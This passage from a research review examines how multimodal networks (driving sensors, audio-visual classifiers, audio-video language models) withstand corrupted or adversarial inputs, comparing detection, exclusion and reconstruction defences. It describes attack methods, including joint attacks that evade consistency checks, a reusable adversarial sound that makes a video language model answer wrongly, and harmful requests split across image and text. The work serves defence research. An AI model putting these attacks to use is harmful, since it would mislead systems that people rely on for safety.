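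*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that the choice of loss affects an attack's strength even against ordinary image classifiers. Alternating between two losses lowered their accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average, depending on the pair. The effect may be larger for a defence that includes a detector. No independent group appears to have re-tested the odd-one-out defence with a joint attack, so its reported robustness is best read as an upper bound.

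### Joint attacks on other consistency checks

In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) used joint attacks to defeat SCEME, a consistency check on single images that looks for objects that do not fit their surroundings. If an attack turns a stop sign at an intersection into a speed limit sign, SCEME can flag the sign as out of place. At its detection threshold, SCEME also flagged 10% of clean images.

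The attack first changes the image until the detector outputs the wrong label. It then searches for internal features close to the current ones that the consistency check would accept. Finally, it changes the image again to produce both those features and the wrong label.

On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, an ordinary attack changed an object's label in 97.0% of cases, but only 19.9% of those successes escaped the check. The joint attack changed the label in 88.6% of cases, and 90.5% of those successes escaped. The share of attempts that both changed the label and escaped the check therefore rose from about 19% to 80%. Attackers who had no access to the target system and trained their own copy instead did almost as well.

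SCEME compares parts of one image, and Yin and colleagues could change all of them. When a joint attack turned a car into a television, for example, it also turned part of the background into a table. An attacker who controls only the camera cannot alter the depth maps to match a false image. Yin and colleagues' result is a strong reason to run a joint attack on the odd-one-out network, but it doesn't predict how well that attack would work.

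Other checks have held up better. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares two networks that process the same street image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines their shapes. A consistency score from 0 to 1 measures how well the objects match in position and label. It averaged 0.91 on clean images and 0.10 under 40-step PGD against the box-drawing network. An attack on both networks raised the score to 0.34, and one that also rewarded agreement between them raised it to 0.52.

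Given one clean and one attacked image, the clean one would still have the higher score about 95% of the time. But by then the attack had cut one network's precision from 29.8 to 1.2 and the other's from 19.8 to 2.7. The check can detect the attack, but neither network can supply a reliable answer. With several sensors, by contrast, a system can exclude the corrupted one and use the rest, which are still clean.

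*Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency* (2021) describes a way to detect attacks on systems that match images of the same person across cameras. It compares the matches that several networks find. Even when the attack targeted all of the networks at once, to make each retrieve the same wrong person, the check detected 88.6% of 211 attacked images. As with Chen and colleagues' result, the defence's designers also designed the attack, so a more determined outsider might evade the check more often.

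### When there is no majority

The odd-one-out method assumes at least three streams and an attack on only one. With only two streams, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which stream to exclude. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) uses a score for how well sound and lip movements are synchronised. A low score can expose an attack but cannot by itself identify the altered stream.

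Many systems have only two streams. For camera-radar systems, Zhou and colleagues recommend combining consistency checks with a separate reliability estimate for each sensor and a way to keep running when one is badly degraded. The separate estimates are needed to decide which sensor to trust when camera and radar disagree. A learned detector might decide this by recognising traces of an attack within one stream, but that is a different task from comparing streams, and an attacker can try to hide those traces.

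Comparing streams is also the wrong test when the harm lies in their combination. Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, consider attackers who split a harmful request between an image and a text prompt so that each looks innocent. Their detector compares a language model's internal predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together, looking for abnormal changes when the model combines the inputs. It is meant to flag the whole request, since there may be no clean stream to fall back on.

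Even with three streams, a model may fail to follow the majority. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested ten models that process video, sound and text. Each question concerned an object or event that people could recognise about equally well from any of the three streams. They then replaced one stream with material about something else, such as the sound of a bell in a clip of a barking dog. Accuracy fell by an average of 9 points. Replacing the text lowered it by 19.5 points, replacing the video by 6.1, and replacing the sound by very little. Although these ordinary contradictions were much easier to handle than worst-case attacks, most models still relied too heavily on text when the other two streams agreed with each other and contradicted it.

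### False inputs that agree with the others

A false input can also escape detection if it agrees with the clean streams on everything they both measure. A camera image gives an object's direction fairly precisely but its distance only roughly. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes the frustum attack, which adds false lidar points while keeping the lidar data consistent with the camera image. An attacker can place the points in line with a real car but at the wrong distance, so both sensors still indicate a car in that direction. The attack got past existing defences against false lidar points. A stereo depth map could expose the error because it gives a second estimate of distance.

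An attacker who can alter two sensors together can make both register the same false object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulated matching false data in camera and lidar and deceived a detector in 85.5% of attempts on KITTI scenes. Such an attack on the odd-one-out detector could put the clean stereo map in the minority, and the fusion step might then exclude the only correct stream. Yang and colleagues left attacks on several streams and attacks with physical objects for later work.

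Excluding a stream also discards any information that only that stream carried. On KITTI this matters little, since any two streams are almost as good as three. On EPIC-Kitchens, the oracle without video frames scored 21.9%, compared with 30.2% for the ordinary network with all three clean streams. Excluding the video frames would therefore lose about 8 points even with perfect detection.

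## The case for reconstructing a corrupted input from the others

Excluding a damaged stream leaves the network with an incomplete input, so some researchers try to repair the stream instead. They train a network to predict from the clean streams what the damaged one should have contained, then pass the prediction to the fusion step. In the car detector, this network could use the two depth maps to predict the features the camera branch would have produced from a clean image.

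Reconstructing a corrupted input from the others works only to the extent that the streams share information. Depth maps show where a car is and how large it is, so a network can predict from them many of the camera features that depend on shape, but they don't show whether a traffic light is red or green.

### Three ways to rebuild a stream

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. A multimodal autoencoder compresses several streams into one shared code. Ngiam and others built an early one for sound and video, and *VIGAN* (2017) describes the usual training method, which is to set one stream to zero and have the network estimate it from the other. With two streams $x = (x_1, x_2)$, an encoder $h$ and a decoder $D$, a typical loss is

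$$\|D(h(x_1, x_2)) - x\|^2 + \|D(h(x_1, 0)) - x\|^2 + \|D(h(0, x_2)) - x\|^2.$$

If no training examples had a stream blanked out, a network with a large enough code could copy each stream to its output. *Analyzing Multimodal Integration in the Variational Autoencoder from an Information-Theoretic Perspective* (2024) explains that blanking prevents this, so the network has to learn how the streams relate. The training resembles modality dropout, except that the network must reconstruct the missing stream as well as work without it.

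Another design predicts one stream's features from another's, which avoids having to reproduce every pixel. *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026) does this for a system that recommends items from their text and images. If $f_t$ and $f_v$ are the text and image features, and $g_{t \to v}$ and $g_{v \to t}$ are small prediction networks, the added loss is

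$$\tfrac12\big(\|g_{t \to v}(f_t) - f_v\|^2 + \|g_{v \to t}(f_v) - f_t\|^2\big).$$

The benefit of the loss term outweighed the drop in accuracy it caused only when the system fused streams by simple addition and a very large share of the data was missing.

In driving, *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) had more success by also using earlier frames. When a camera or lidar drops out, its module predicts that sensor's current features $\hat F$ from features stored over the previous six frames. Training minimizes $\|\hat F - F\|^2$, where $F$ is the real feature map. A later stage refines the prediction with the other sensor's features, giving less weight to places where the module estimates its predictions are unreliable.

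The module was attached to four existing detectors without retraining them, and tested on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The table gives mean average precision when each sensor independently drops out 30% of the time.

| Detector | No drop | 30% drop | 30% drop with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.73 | 43.26 | 50.59 |
| CMT | 70.07 | 42.90 | 58.77 |
| UniBEV | 64.24 | 48.86 | 56.56 |
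| MEFormer | 71.49 | 45.37 | 59.02 |

UniBEV and MEFormer were already designed for missing sensors, yet they also gained 8 to 14 points. But at this rate both sensors are missing in about 9% of frames, and only the stored frames can help then. So some of the gain comes from the stored frames, not from predicting one sensor from another.

Networks trained on squared error tend to predict an average of the possibilities. If a light could equally well be red or green, the prediction is a mixture that matches neither. A generative model instead samples one plausible version. Diffusion models, the most common choice in recent work, learn to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to a real feature vector and has a network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimate that noise, given the noisy vector $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the features $c$ of an available stream:

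$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2.$$

A diffusion model rebuilds a missing stream by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. *DifFUSER* (2024) applies this to camera and lidar features, and randomly drops one sensor's features during training.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used diffusion to restore missing image or text features for CLIP, a widely used image–text model whose weights they left unchanged (*Enhancing Foundation VLM Robustness to Missing Modality*). They trained one model to restore text from images and another to do the reverse. An added loss requires each restored feature to be useful for predicting the other stream. In one test, 35% of examples had only an image, 35% had only text, and the rest had both. Accuracy at detecting hateful posts was 83.04%, compared with 75.73% for the best competing method. The lead was smaller on food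 classification, 84.11% to 82.26%.

Part of this lead may come from the diffusion models' training data, which contained about 3 million image–text pairs. With a smaller version of CLIP, cutting this to 68,000 pairs lowered accuracy on hateful posts from 82.00% to 78.34%. A more controlled test kept two existing methods and replaced only their placeholders for missing streams with restored features. Scores rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.34 to 3.95 points.

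### Layer-specific Lipschitz modulation

These driving and image–text methods deal with missing streams. Altinses and Schwung (2026), in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, address corrupted ones, and combine a detector with a corrector. Their analysis uses the Lipschitz constant of a network $f$,

$$L_f = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|},$$

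which is the most that the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. A detector should have a high constant, so that a small fault produces a noticeable change. A corrector should have a low one, so that the fault has little effect on the output. Training a single network for both purposes therefore forces a compromise.

The type of layer matters too. In a dense layer, every output depends on every input, so one faulty value slightly changes all the outputs. In a convolutional layer, the fault reaches only a few neighbouring outputs and stands out more. Altinses and Schwung therefore use convolutional layers to encode the streams and dense layers to correct them. Training has two stages:

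1. Train a multimodal autoencoder on clean camera images and robot motion readings, then freeze it. Training it on corrupted inputs would teach the encoder to suppress the signs of a fault that the detector needs.
2. Corrupt the inputs artificially and train the corrector $C$ to turn the faulty code $z'$ into one from which the frozen decoder can reproduce the clean inputs. In the same stage, train the detector to recognise faults.

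The second stage minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,\max(0,\; 0.5 - \|u - u'\|) + \|C(z) - C(z')\|^2.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The middle term keeps the clean and faulty representations before correction, $u$ and $u'$, at least 0.5 apart. The last term pulls the clean and faulty codes together after correction. Training also triples the gradients in the detection layers to make those layers more sensitive, while limiting the total gradient and penalizing sensitivity in the corrector.

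The tests of the method used three simulated robot datasets, with artificial faults that left at least one stream clean. The table gives the combined test error for the image and the motion readings, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Plain multimodal autoencoder | Best competing method | Lipschitz method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 1.599 | 0.835 | 0.523 |
| One welding robot | 1.364 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
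| Two welding robots | 1.283 | 0.945 | 0.855 |

The method clearly outperformed its competitors on the simple robot. On the welding tasks, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs of the best competitor. With two robots, it reconstructed motion best, but its image error was almost four times that of the best method for images (0.078 against 0.020).

On the simple robot, removing the sensitivity controls raised the error from 0.523 to 0.645, which supports using different constraints for different layers. The theoretical explanation is less secure. Altinses and Schwung estimate a Lipschitz constant above 2 for the detector and about 0.01 for the corrector. The corrector estimate probably does not describe the complete corrector, because a constant that small would make the codes of different scenes almost identical, and the decoder could not then reproduce each scene accurately.

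### Finding the fault and repairing it

A good reconstructor fills in a corrupted stream but does not identify which stream is corrupted. ModalPatch, for example, starts predicting a sensor's features when that sensor is absent. If the sensor instead delivers a false image, ModalPatch treats the image as available and uses its features directly.

The detector of Altinses and Schwung correctly classified 99.9% of clean inputs but misclassified 15.9% of motion-sensor faults and 13.9% of camera faults as clean. They attribute these errors to mild faults that resemble normal variation. In their proposed factory system, inputs classified as clean skip the corrector, so about one fault in seven would pass through uncorrected. Giving correction more weight in the loss reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 84.5% across the settings they tried.

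When the detector reported a fault, it almost never mistook a camera fault for a motion sensor fault, or the reverse. Disagreement between two streams does not show which one is faulty, so the detector must have learned what the simulated faults look like within each stream. A new type of fault, or an attack, might not look the same.

A system can also use reconstruction error to detect corruption, by predicting each stream from the others and flagging the one that differs most from its prediction. But a corrupted camera image spoils any lidar prediction that uses it, so the stream with the largest error is not always the corrupted one.

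### Does a rebuilt stream add any evidence?

The main objection is that a rebuilt stream contains nothing new about the scene. If a network computes $\hat x_1 = r(x_2, x_3)$ from the two clean streams, then

$$I(Y;\, \hat x_1, x_2, x_3) = I(Y;\, x_2, x_3).$$

The same holds if a generative model adds randomness. A diffusion model may produce a sharp image of a green light, but if the depth maps contain no information about the colour, the green comes from how often lights were green in the model's training data.

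*MUST* (2026) predicts patients' survival from tissue images and genetic data. It separates each stream's features into a part shared with the other stream and a part specific to that stream. If the genetic data are missing, a diffusion model generates their specific part from the shared part and a learned marker. The generated part can reflect typical patterns among patients, but it cannot reveal a mutation that left no trace in the tissue image.

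The objection only partly applies to ModalPatch, because earlier frames contain evidence that the current streams lack. A reconstructor can also use knowledge from additional training data, as Dai and colleagues' models do. That knowledge can help interpret the clean streams better, but it reveals nothing further about the missing one.

Reconstruction can help a fixed downstream network that expects every stream, but in theory a network trained on the filled-in data has little need for an accurate reconstruction. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proved that almost any smooth way of filling in missing values allows the best possible predictions, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible learner. Even a constant can work, because the learner can treat it as a code for "missing".

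They also showed that a predictor built for complete data does well with averages filled in for missing values if its output is nearly linear in those values, or if the other inputs determine them closely. Neither condition holds when predicting braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, if the missing speed is equally likely to be 10 or 30 metres per second. Filling in the average speed of 20 gives a square of 400, whereas the average of the two squares is 500.

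Better reconstruction can improve prediction only slightly. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, compared four ways of filling in missing values on 19 tabular datasets. They measured both reconstruction and prediction by $R^2$, the share of variation explained. Prediction typically improved by at most a tenth as much as reconstruction, and by even less if the model also received a mask showing which values were missing. For XGBoost, the strongest predictor, raising the reconstruction $R^2$ by 0.3 raised the prediction $R^2$ by only about 0.0075.

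*Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for multimodal networks. It reimplemented IMDer, a diffusion method, and MMP, a feature-prediction method, and tested them on hospital records with laboratory results, X-rays and heart recordings. Neither reliably beat a simple network that masks out missing streams. IMDer took 203 seconds per training epoch, compared with 14.6 for the simple network.

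Studies that compare reconstruction only with filling in zeros can overstate its value. For example, *A Generative Imputation Method for Multimodal Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) reports 86.87% accuracy with generated brain-scan data, 9.4% better than with zeros. A network that masks the missing scan would be a stronger baseline.

Treating a rebuilt stream as real evidence can also do harm. Suppose the lidar fails, the camera correctly places a car 20 metres away, and an attack changes the stereo estimate to 80 metres. If the system rebuilds the lidar map from the stereo map, it has two estimates of 80 and one of 20, so even the median is wrong.

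Networks rely on substitutes for missing inputs. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured how much each type of medical data contributed to a model's predictions. Across five ways of handling missing data, tests that the model never received accounted for 12% to 23% of the total contribution, and 28% to 45% when four were missing. The share was lowest when the model also received a mask showing which tests were missing.

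### Using what remains of the damaged stream

Defenders of reconstruction reply that a corrupted stream usually still contains useful information. A camera image with mud on one corner still shows the rest of the road. Since extra inputs never reduce the available information, a repair network that also receives the damaged stream can in principle do better than a system that excludes it. Even an attacked image retains much of the original, since under the running example's attack budget every original pixel value lies within 16 of the received value on a 256-level scale.

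Repairing a damaged stream is better than excluding it only if the network can estimate how badly the stream is damaged. Suppose the clean streams give the distance to a car with an error variance of 4, and the damaged lidar gives an independent estimate that also has a variance of 4. Averaging the two cuts the variance to 2. If worse damage raises the lidar's variance to 36, the best weighted average has a variance of 3.6, slightly better than the 4 from excluding the lidar. But if the network fails to detect the extra damage and keeps weighting the estimates equally, the variance rises to 10.

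*Mixture of Disentangled Experts with Missing Modalities for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trains small networks to recover complete features from corrupted ones. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) separates camera and lidar features into shared and sensor-specific parts. The shared parts of the two sensors do not always fail together, so one can compensate for the other, and the sensor-specific parts supplement them. Three subnetworks handle damage to the camera, the lidar or both.

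The argument supports giving the network the damaged stream, but not necessarily reconstructing it, because a fusion network trained on corrupted inputs could extract the same information directly. Comparing repair, exclusion and direct training on the same faults would settle the question, but such comparisons appear to be scarce. Altinses and Schwung measured only how closely the repaired data matched the originals, not whether the repair improved a later decision. Xia and colleagues found that partly corrupted radio-tag readings could do more harm than no readings at all, which shows that ordinary fusion does not always achieve the theoretical benefit.

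### Attackers who know the reconstructor

Altinses and Schwung, Li and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues tested simulated faults or missing streams, not attacks. *CoDefend* (2025) targets attacks by training a diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images to remove the perturbation, guided by a text instruction. Because the model learns from examples of attacks, the important test is against new attacks designed to survive the cleaning.

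The nearest evidence on that question comes from single images. *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) cleans an image with an autoencoder $p$ before classifying it. Its designers also tried an attack that takes gradient steps to raise

$$J(x, y) + \beta\,\|x - p(x)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the classification loss. The second term is meant to keep the reconstruction error low so that the attack escapes notice, which requires a negative $\beta$. The attack succeeded to some extent, mostly by changing the edges of objects, but the defence still did considerably better than adversarial training. This is modest support for repair, since the designers also chose the attack, and the autoencoder had no clean second stream to help it.

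If a reconstructor rebuilds the camera features from the depth maps alone, an attacker who controls only the camera cannot influence the result once the system has flagged the camera. Using the damaged image as well may recover more detail, but it gives the attacker some influence again. An adaptive attack should therefore run PGD through the detector, the reconstructor and the final network together.

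The attack should also be designed to make the detector flag the wrong stream. If a false camera image makes the detector flag the lidar, the reconstructor replaces correct lidar data with a prediction based partly on the false image. Excluding the flagged stream would also discard the correct lidar data, but it would not create a second stream that supports the attacker's version of the scene.

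## The sceptical case and the evidence from audio-visual models

The methods described so far all assume that a network can use its clean streams to compensate for a bad one. Sceptics argue that each added stream gives an attacker another input to manipulate, and that fusion can make a network easier to mislead than a simpler one.

Suppose a network recognises a violin from an image with a margin of 2 over the next-best answer, and no attack within the budget can lower that margin by more than 1.5. The network is safe. Adding sound raises the margin to 3, which makes the network more resistant to attacks on the image, but an attack on the sound can lower the margin by 4 and so change the answer.

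Multimodal networks are harder to protect against a corrupted stream when their streams carry complementary information. If two clips have the same picture but different sounds and different correct answers, a network that gets both right must let the sound change its answer. An attacker who controls the sound can then change the answer by swapping one sound for the other. Training can force the attacker to make a larger change, but it cannot remove the network's dependence on the sound without losing the accuracy that the sound provides.

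### Attacks on event recognition

Tian and Xu ran one of the first tests of this argument in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021). Their inspiration was the McGurk effect, an illusion in which a person hears one speech sound, sees lips forming another, and perceives a third.

Their network receives six seconds of sound and a single video frame. Two branches compute 512 features each, and a final layer classifies the event from the concatenated features. For comparison, they trained separate networks on sound alone and on images alone. They used the datasets MIT-MUSIC (solos on 11 instruments), Kinetics-Sounds (27 human actions) and AVE (28 kinds of event). The table gives accuracy in percent, and the attacks use ten-step PGD.

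| Network and input | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone, clean | 59.62 | 35.99 | 29.85 |
| Image alone, clean | 81.73 | 66.08 | 65.17 |
| Both, clean | 88.46 | 72.42 | 70.40 |
| Both, sound attacked | 13.46 | 6.22 | 20.15 |
| Both, image attacked | 1.92 | 1.90 | 11.44 |
| Both, both attacked | 0.00 | 0.77 | 1.99 |

On clean data, adding sound to the image raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. On MIT-MUSIC, an attack on the sound alone lowered the joint network's accuracy by 75 points. It classified 14 of the 104 test clips correctly, while the image-only network classified 85. A variant of PGD that adds momentum to its steps lowered the joint network's accuracy further, to 6.73%.

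These networks were trained only on clean data, so the results apply to ordinary training and do not rule out a better method. The results match the collapse that Yang and colleagues found in three-stream networks.

Tian and Xu also trained a network to locate the source of a sound in a picture. The network compares the sound's features with those of each image region and gives more weight to regions that match. In their examples, an attack on the sound alone made the network mark the wrong region of an unchanged picture. When one stream directs attention within another, an attacker who controls the first also influences which parts of the clean stream the network uses.

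### Five ways to combine sound and image

Tian and Xu next compared fusion methods on MIT-MUSIC. Besides adding or concatenating the features, they tried FiLM, in which the sound features scale and shift the image features, and two gated versions, in which each stream computes weights between 0 and 1 for the other's features. For the attacks in this test, they used the weaker, one-step fast gradient sign method.

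| Fusion | Clean | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concatenation | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| FiLM | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated sum | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
| Gated concatenation | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

With all five fusion methods, an attack on one stream left the joint network less accurate than a network that used only the clean stream. Concatenation did best, and Tian and Xu suggest that more mixing of the streams inside the fusion step makes a network less robust. The evidence for this comes mainly from attacks on the sound. When the image was attacked, sum and concatenation tied, and the best and worst of the five methods differed by six clips. The gates were not trained against attacks, so their poor results are little evidence of how gates with that training would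 perform.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues also found concatenation relatively robust on Kinetics-Sounds, but it lost this advantage against a stronger attack. They used seven other networks together to compute one-step perturbations of both streams, without access to the target network. This attack had an average success rate of up to 79.9% against networks that used concatenation.

### Dissimilar features and a memory bank

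The defence that Tian and Xu propose has two parts. The first changes the training loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{f_a \cdot f_v}{\|f_a\|\,\|f_v\|},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $f_a$ and $f_v$ are the sound and image features. The added term is their cosine similarity, so training pushes the two streams' features apart. This may seem backwards, since sound and picture show the same event. Tian and Xu argue that forcing the features to match would discard what only one stream carries. If the streams stay separate, the features of each class can form a tighter cluster within each stream, and an attacker has to move them further to reach another class.

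The second part cleans the features with a memory bank, a matrix $M_a$ of sound features from clean training clips and a matching matrix $M_v$ for images. For an attacked sound feature $f_a^{\text{adv}}$, the defence finds a few stored features whose weighted sum comes close to it:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \|f_a^{\text{adv}} - M_a\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1.$$

The penalty on $\alpha$ sets most weights to zero. The reconstruction $M_a\alpha$ can contain only patterns found in clean clips, so it should lose much of the perturbation. The network then uses the average of the reconstruction and the original feature. It treats images the same way, and neither stream helps repair the other.

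The table gives accuracy on MIT-MUSIC under the one-step attack. PCL is an earlier defence for image classifiers that pulls examples of a class together and pushes classes apart.

| Network | Clean | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, undefended | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| Joint, similar features | 89.42 | 52.88 | 45.19 | 31.73 |
| Joint, dissimilar features | 91.35 | 70.19 | 46.15 | 36.54 |
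| Joint, memory bank | 89.42 | 53.85 | 50.00 | 20.19 |
| Joint, full defence | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |
| Joint, PCL | 83.65 | 81.73 | 37.50 | 36.54 |
| Image alone | 81.73 | 81.73 | 11.54 | 11.54 |
| Sound alone | 59.62 | 0.00 | 59.62 | 0.00 |

The full defence gained 21 points when the sound was attacked and 9 when the image was, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Most of the gain against sound attacks came from the dissimilar features, while the memory bank helped more against image attacks.

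These figures are limited evidence because the attack was weak. The undefended network's accuracy was 51.92% under the one-step attack on sound but only 13.46% under PGD, so the defended network might also lose much of its accuracy under PGD. Zhang, Liang and colleagues later attacked several defences with a stronger method, and the group without adversarial training, which included this defence, did worse.

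The benefit of dissimilar features may also depend on the task. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Push-Pull*, defended a network that detects whether a visible person is speaking. Their loss separates speech from non-speech but pulls the sound and image features of each class together, the reverse of Tian and Xu's approach. They report that, when both streams were attacked, the network scored 33.14 points higher than with adversarial training. The network has to determine whether the voice belongs to the face, so matching features across streams may be more useful here than for naming an instrument.

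### Robustness from ignoring a stream

Tian and Xu warn that a network can appear robust to attacks on a stream because it hardly uses that stream. They give the example of PCL, whose accuracy on MIT-MUSIC fell by only 2 points when the sound was attacked. On AVE, its accuracy was 61.94% on clean clips, 61.69% with the sound attacked, and 17.91% with the image attacked, whether or not the sound was attacked too. The network trained on images alone had similar accuracy, with 65.17% on clean clips and 17.66% under an image attack.

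Averaging accuracy over the three attacks favours networks that behave this way. Tian and Xu therefore propose a relative improvement score, which adds clean accuracy to that average and subtracts the same sum for the undefended network. But the image-only network still scores 4.55 on Kinetics-Sounds and 3.56 on AVE, so a positive score does not prove that a network uses both streams. It is better to examine each attack separately and check whether the joint network beats the best single stream on clean data. PCL beats the best single stream by 1.92 points, or two clips, on MIT-MUSIC but falls short of it on AVE.

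The speaker detector that Chen, Wu and colleagues attacked is a less clear case. They chose 450 clips that it had classified correctly, so its precision started at 100%. PGD lowered it to 99% when applied to the sound, 77% when applied to the image and 65.2% when applied to both. The clean sound must have been supporting some of the correct answers, because attacking both inputs lowered precision 12 points further than attacking the image alone, although the 99% result on its own suggests that the detector ignores sound. The limit on changes to the sound was also numerically a thousand times smaller than the limit for the image. Because the two inputs have different scales, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between the sound and image results comes from the network and how much from the limits.

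### Sound-only attacks on large audio-video models

More recent evidence comes from language models that answer questions about videos with sound. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have studied attacks on audio and video less than attacks on images and text, and their evaluation methods remain fragmented.

In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) changed only the sound. They used the model's gradients to learn a single ten-second sound, which they added to every clip and repeated when a clip was longer. Their main target was VideoLLAMA2, which answered 95.6% of the questions correctly on AVQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday videos. Many AVQA questions require both sound and picture.

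They tried six goals for the attack and a seventh that combined them. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The last column, calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratios, compares the energy of the distortion with that of the original sound.

| Goal of the attack | Success, % | Distortion relative to original |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less probable | 10.27 | 14.1 |
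| Change the features from the audio branch | 89.12 | 1.5 |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.72 | 1.3 |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.21 | 0.9 |
| Randomize attention | 17.24 | 1.0 |
| Change the model's internal states | 15.13 | 0.9 |
| All six combined | 96.03 | 4.2 |

The combined attack cut accuracy to 3.9% with the video untouched. It more than tripled the model's average attention to the sound, while attention to the video fell slightly, so the model relied more on the attacked stream. The model's average confidence in the wrong answers was 0.85, compared with 0.93 on clean clips, so low confidence would be a poor warning sign.

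The most successful attack added far more energy than the original sound contained. Hussain and colleagues give two of the other attacks as examples of low distortion, but the one on the audio features added 1.5 times the energy of the original, and the one that increases attention to the sound added 0.9 times. They succeeded 89.12% and 56.21% of the time, respectively. Loudness alone does not explain the result, because a perturbation trained to change the audio features on videos of musical performances succeeded 89.07% of the time on such videos but only 2.30% of the time on AVQA.

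Attacks also transferred poorly between models. A perturbation that succeeded in 10.27% of cases on VideoLLAMA2 succeeded in 4.61% on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 3.62% on Qwen 3 Omni. But this test used the least effective of the six goals, so it does not show how well the strongest attack would transfer. Direct attacks on the two Qwen models with the same goal succeeded 5.10% and 4.40% of the time. These low rates are weak evidence of robustness, because a longer search with more training clips raised the same attack's success on VideoLLAMA2 from 10.27% to 93.15%.

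A loud, reusable sound would be a practical threat if it worked through a loudspeaker. Hussain and colleagues simulated room acoustics in the version of their work presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, and report that the attacks remained effective. Sadasivan et al. (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played adversarial noise through the air and degraded the answers of language models that take audio. Those models had no video, so the experiment supports the claim that the attack is physically feasible but does not test whether clean video would have helped.

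### Speech recognition with lip images

Speech recognition offers the best evidence against general scepticism about fusion, because lip movements clearly help when the sound is noisy. *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios* (2026) compares an audio-visual recogniser with Whisper, a widely used audio-only recogniser. The larger recent version of Whisper was slightly better on clean speech, but its errors rose much faster as the researchers added white noise. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the lip images may not account for the whole gap.

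Razlighi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Read My Lips*, built a system that can stop using the sound when it is too damaged. A lip reader suggests several transcripts, a language model corrects them from context, and a generator produces clean speech. The system runs the generator several times, with the damaged sound or with silence, and with different transcripts. It then measures how much the sound supports each resulting transcript $y$:

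$$e_A(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{sound}) - \log p(y \mid \text{silence}).$$

When noise drowns out the speech, the recording hardly supports any transcript better than silence does, so this score stays near zero. A similar score compares the moving lips with a frozen mouth. The system combines the scores to choose its output, and as noise increases, it more often chooses transcripts generated from silence. In one test clip, the babble had 100 times the energy of the speech. Every transcript that used the noisy sound failed, and the system chose one generated from silence.

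Training audio-visual models for noise can make them worse on clean input, as it can in driving. *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation* (2025) describes a speech recogniser trained on both corrupted audio and corrupted lip video. More corruption during training improved its results in noise, but the researchers limited the amount so that the recogniser would still work well on cleaner recordings.

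None of these three studies involved an attacker. The scoring rule in *Read My Lips* handles babble well because babble does not favour any particular sentence. An attacker would look for a change to the sound that strongly favours a false sentence, which would give the damaged stream a high score.

Ma and colleagues used an iterative attack to cut the accuracy of an audio-visual recogniser that identifies 500 spoken words from 97.20% to 0.07% or less. They changed both streams at once, so their result does not show whether clean lip images protect against an attack on the sound. Experiments that attack only one stream of such a recogniser appear to be scarce.

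The synchronisation check was less reliable against better attacks. Given one clean and one attacked clip, it ranked them correctly 99% of the time for the largest one-step attack but 77% of the time for the smallest iterative one. None of the attacks was designed to keep the two streams synchronised.

### Two comparisons with opposite answers

Wang and colleagues found that detectors combining camera and lidar resisted attacks on one sensor better than detectors that used only that sensor. Tian and Xu concluded that fusion can weaken a network under the same kind of attack. These findings are compatible because the two studies addressed different questions.

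Fusion helps if the attacked joint network performs better than a network that has only the attacked stream, and it hurts if the joint network performs worse than a network that has only the clean stream. Both are true in Tian and Xu's results under the one-step attack, where the joint network falls between the two single-stream networks on every dataset.

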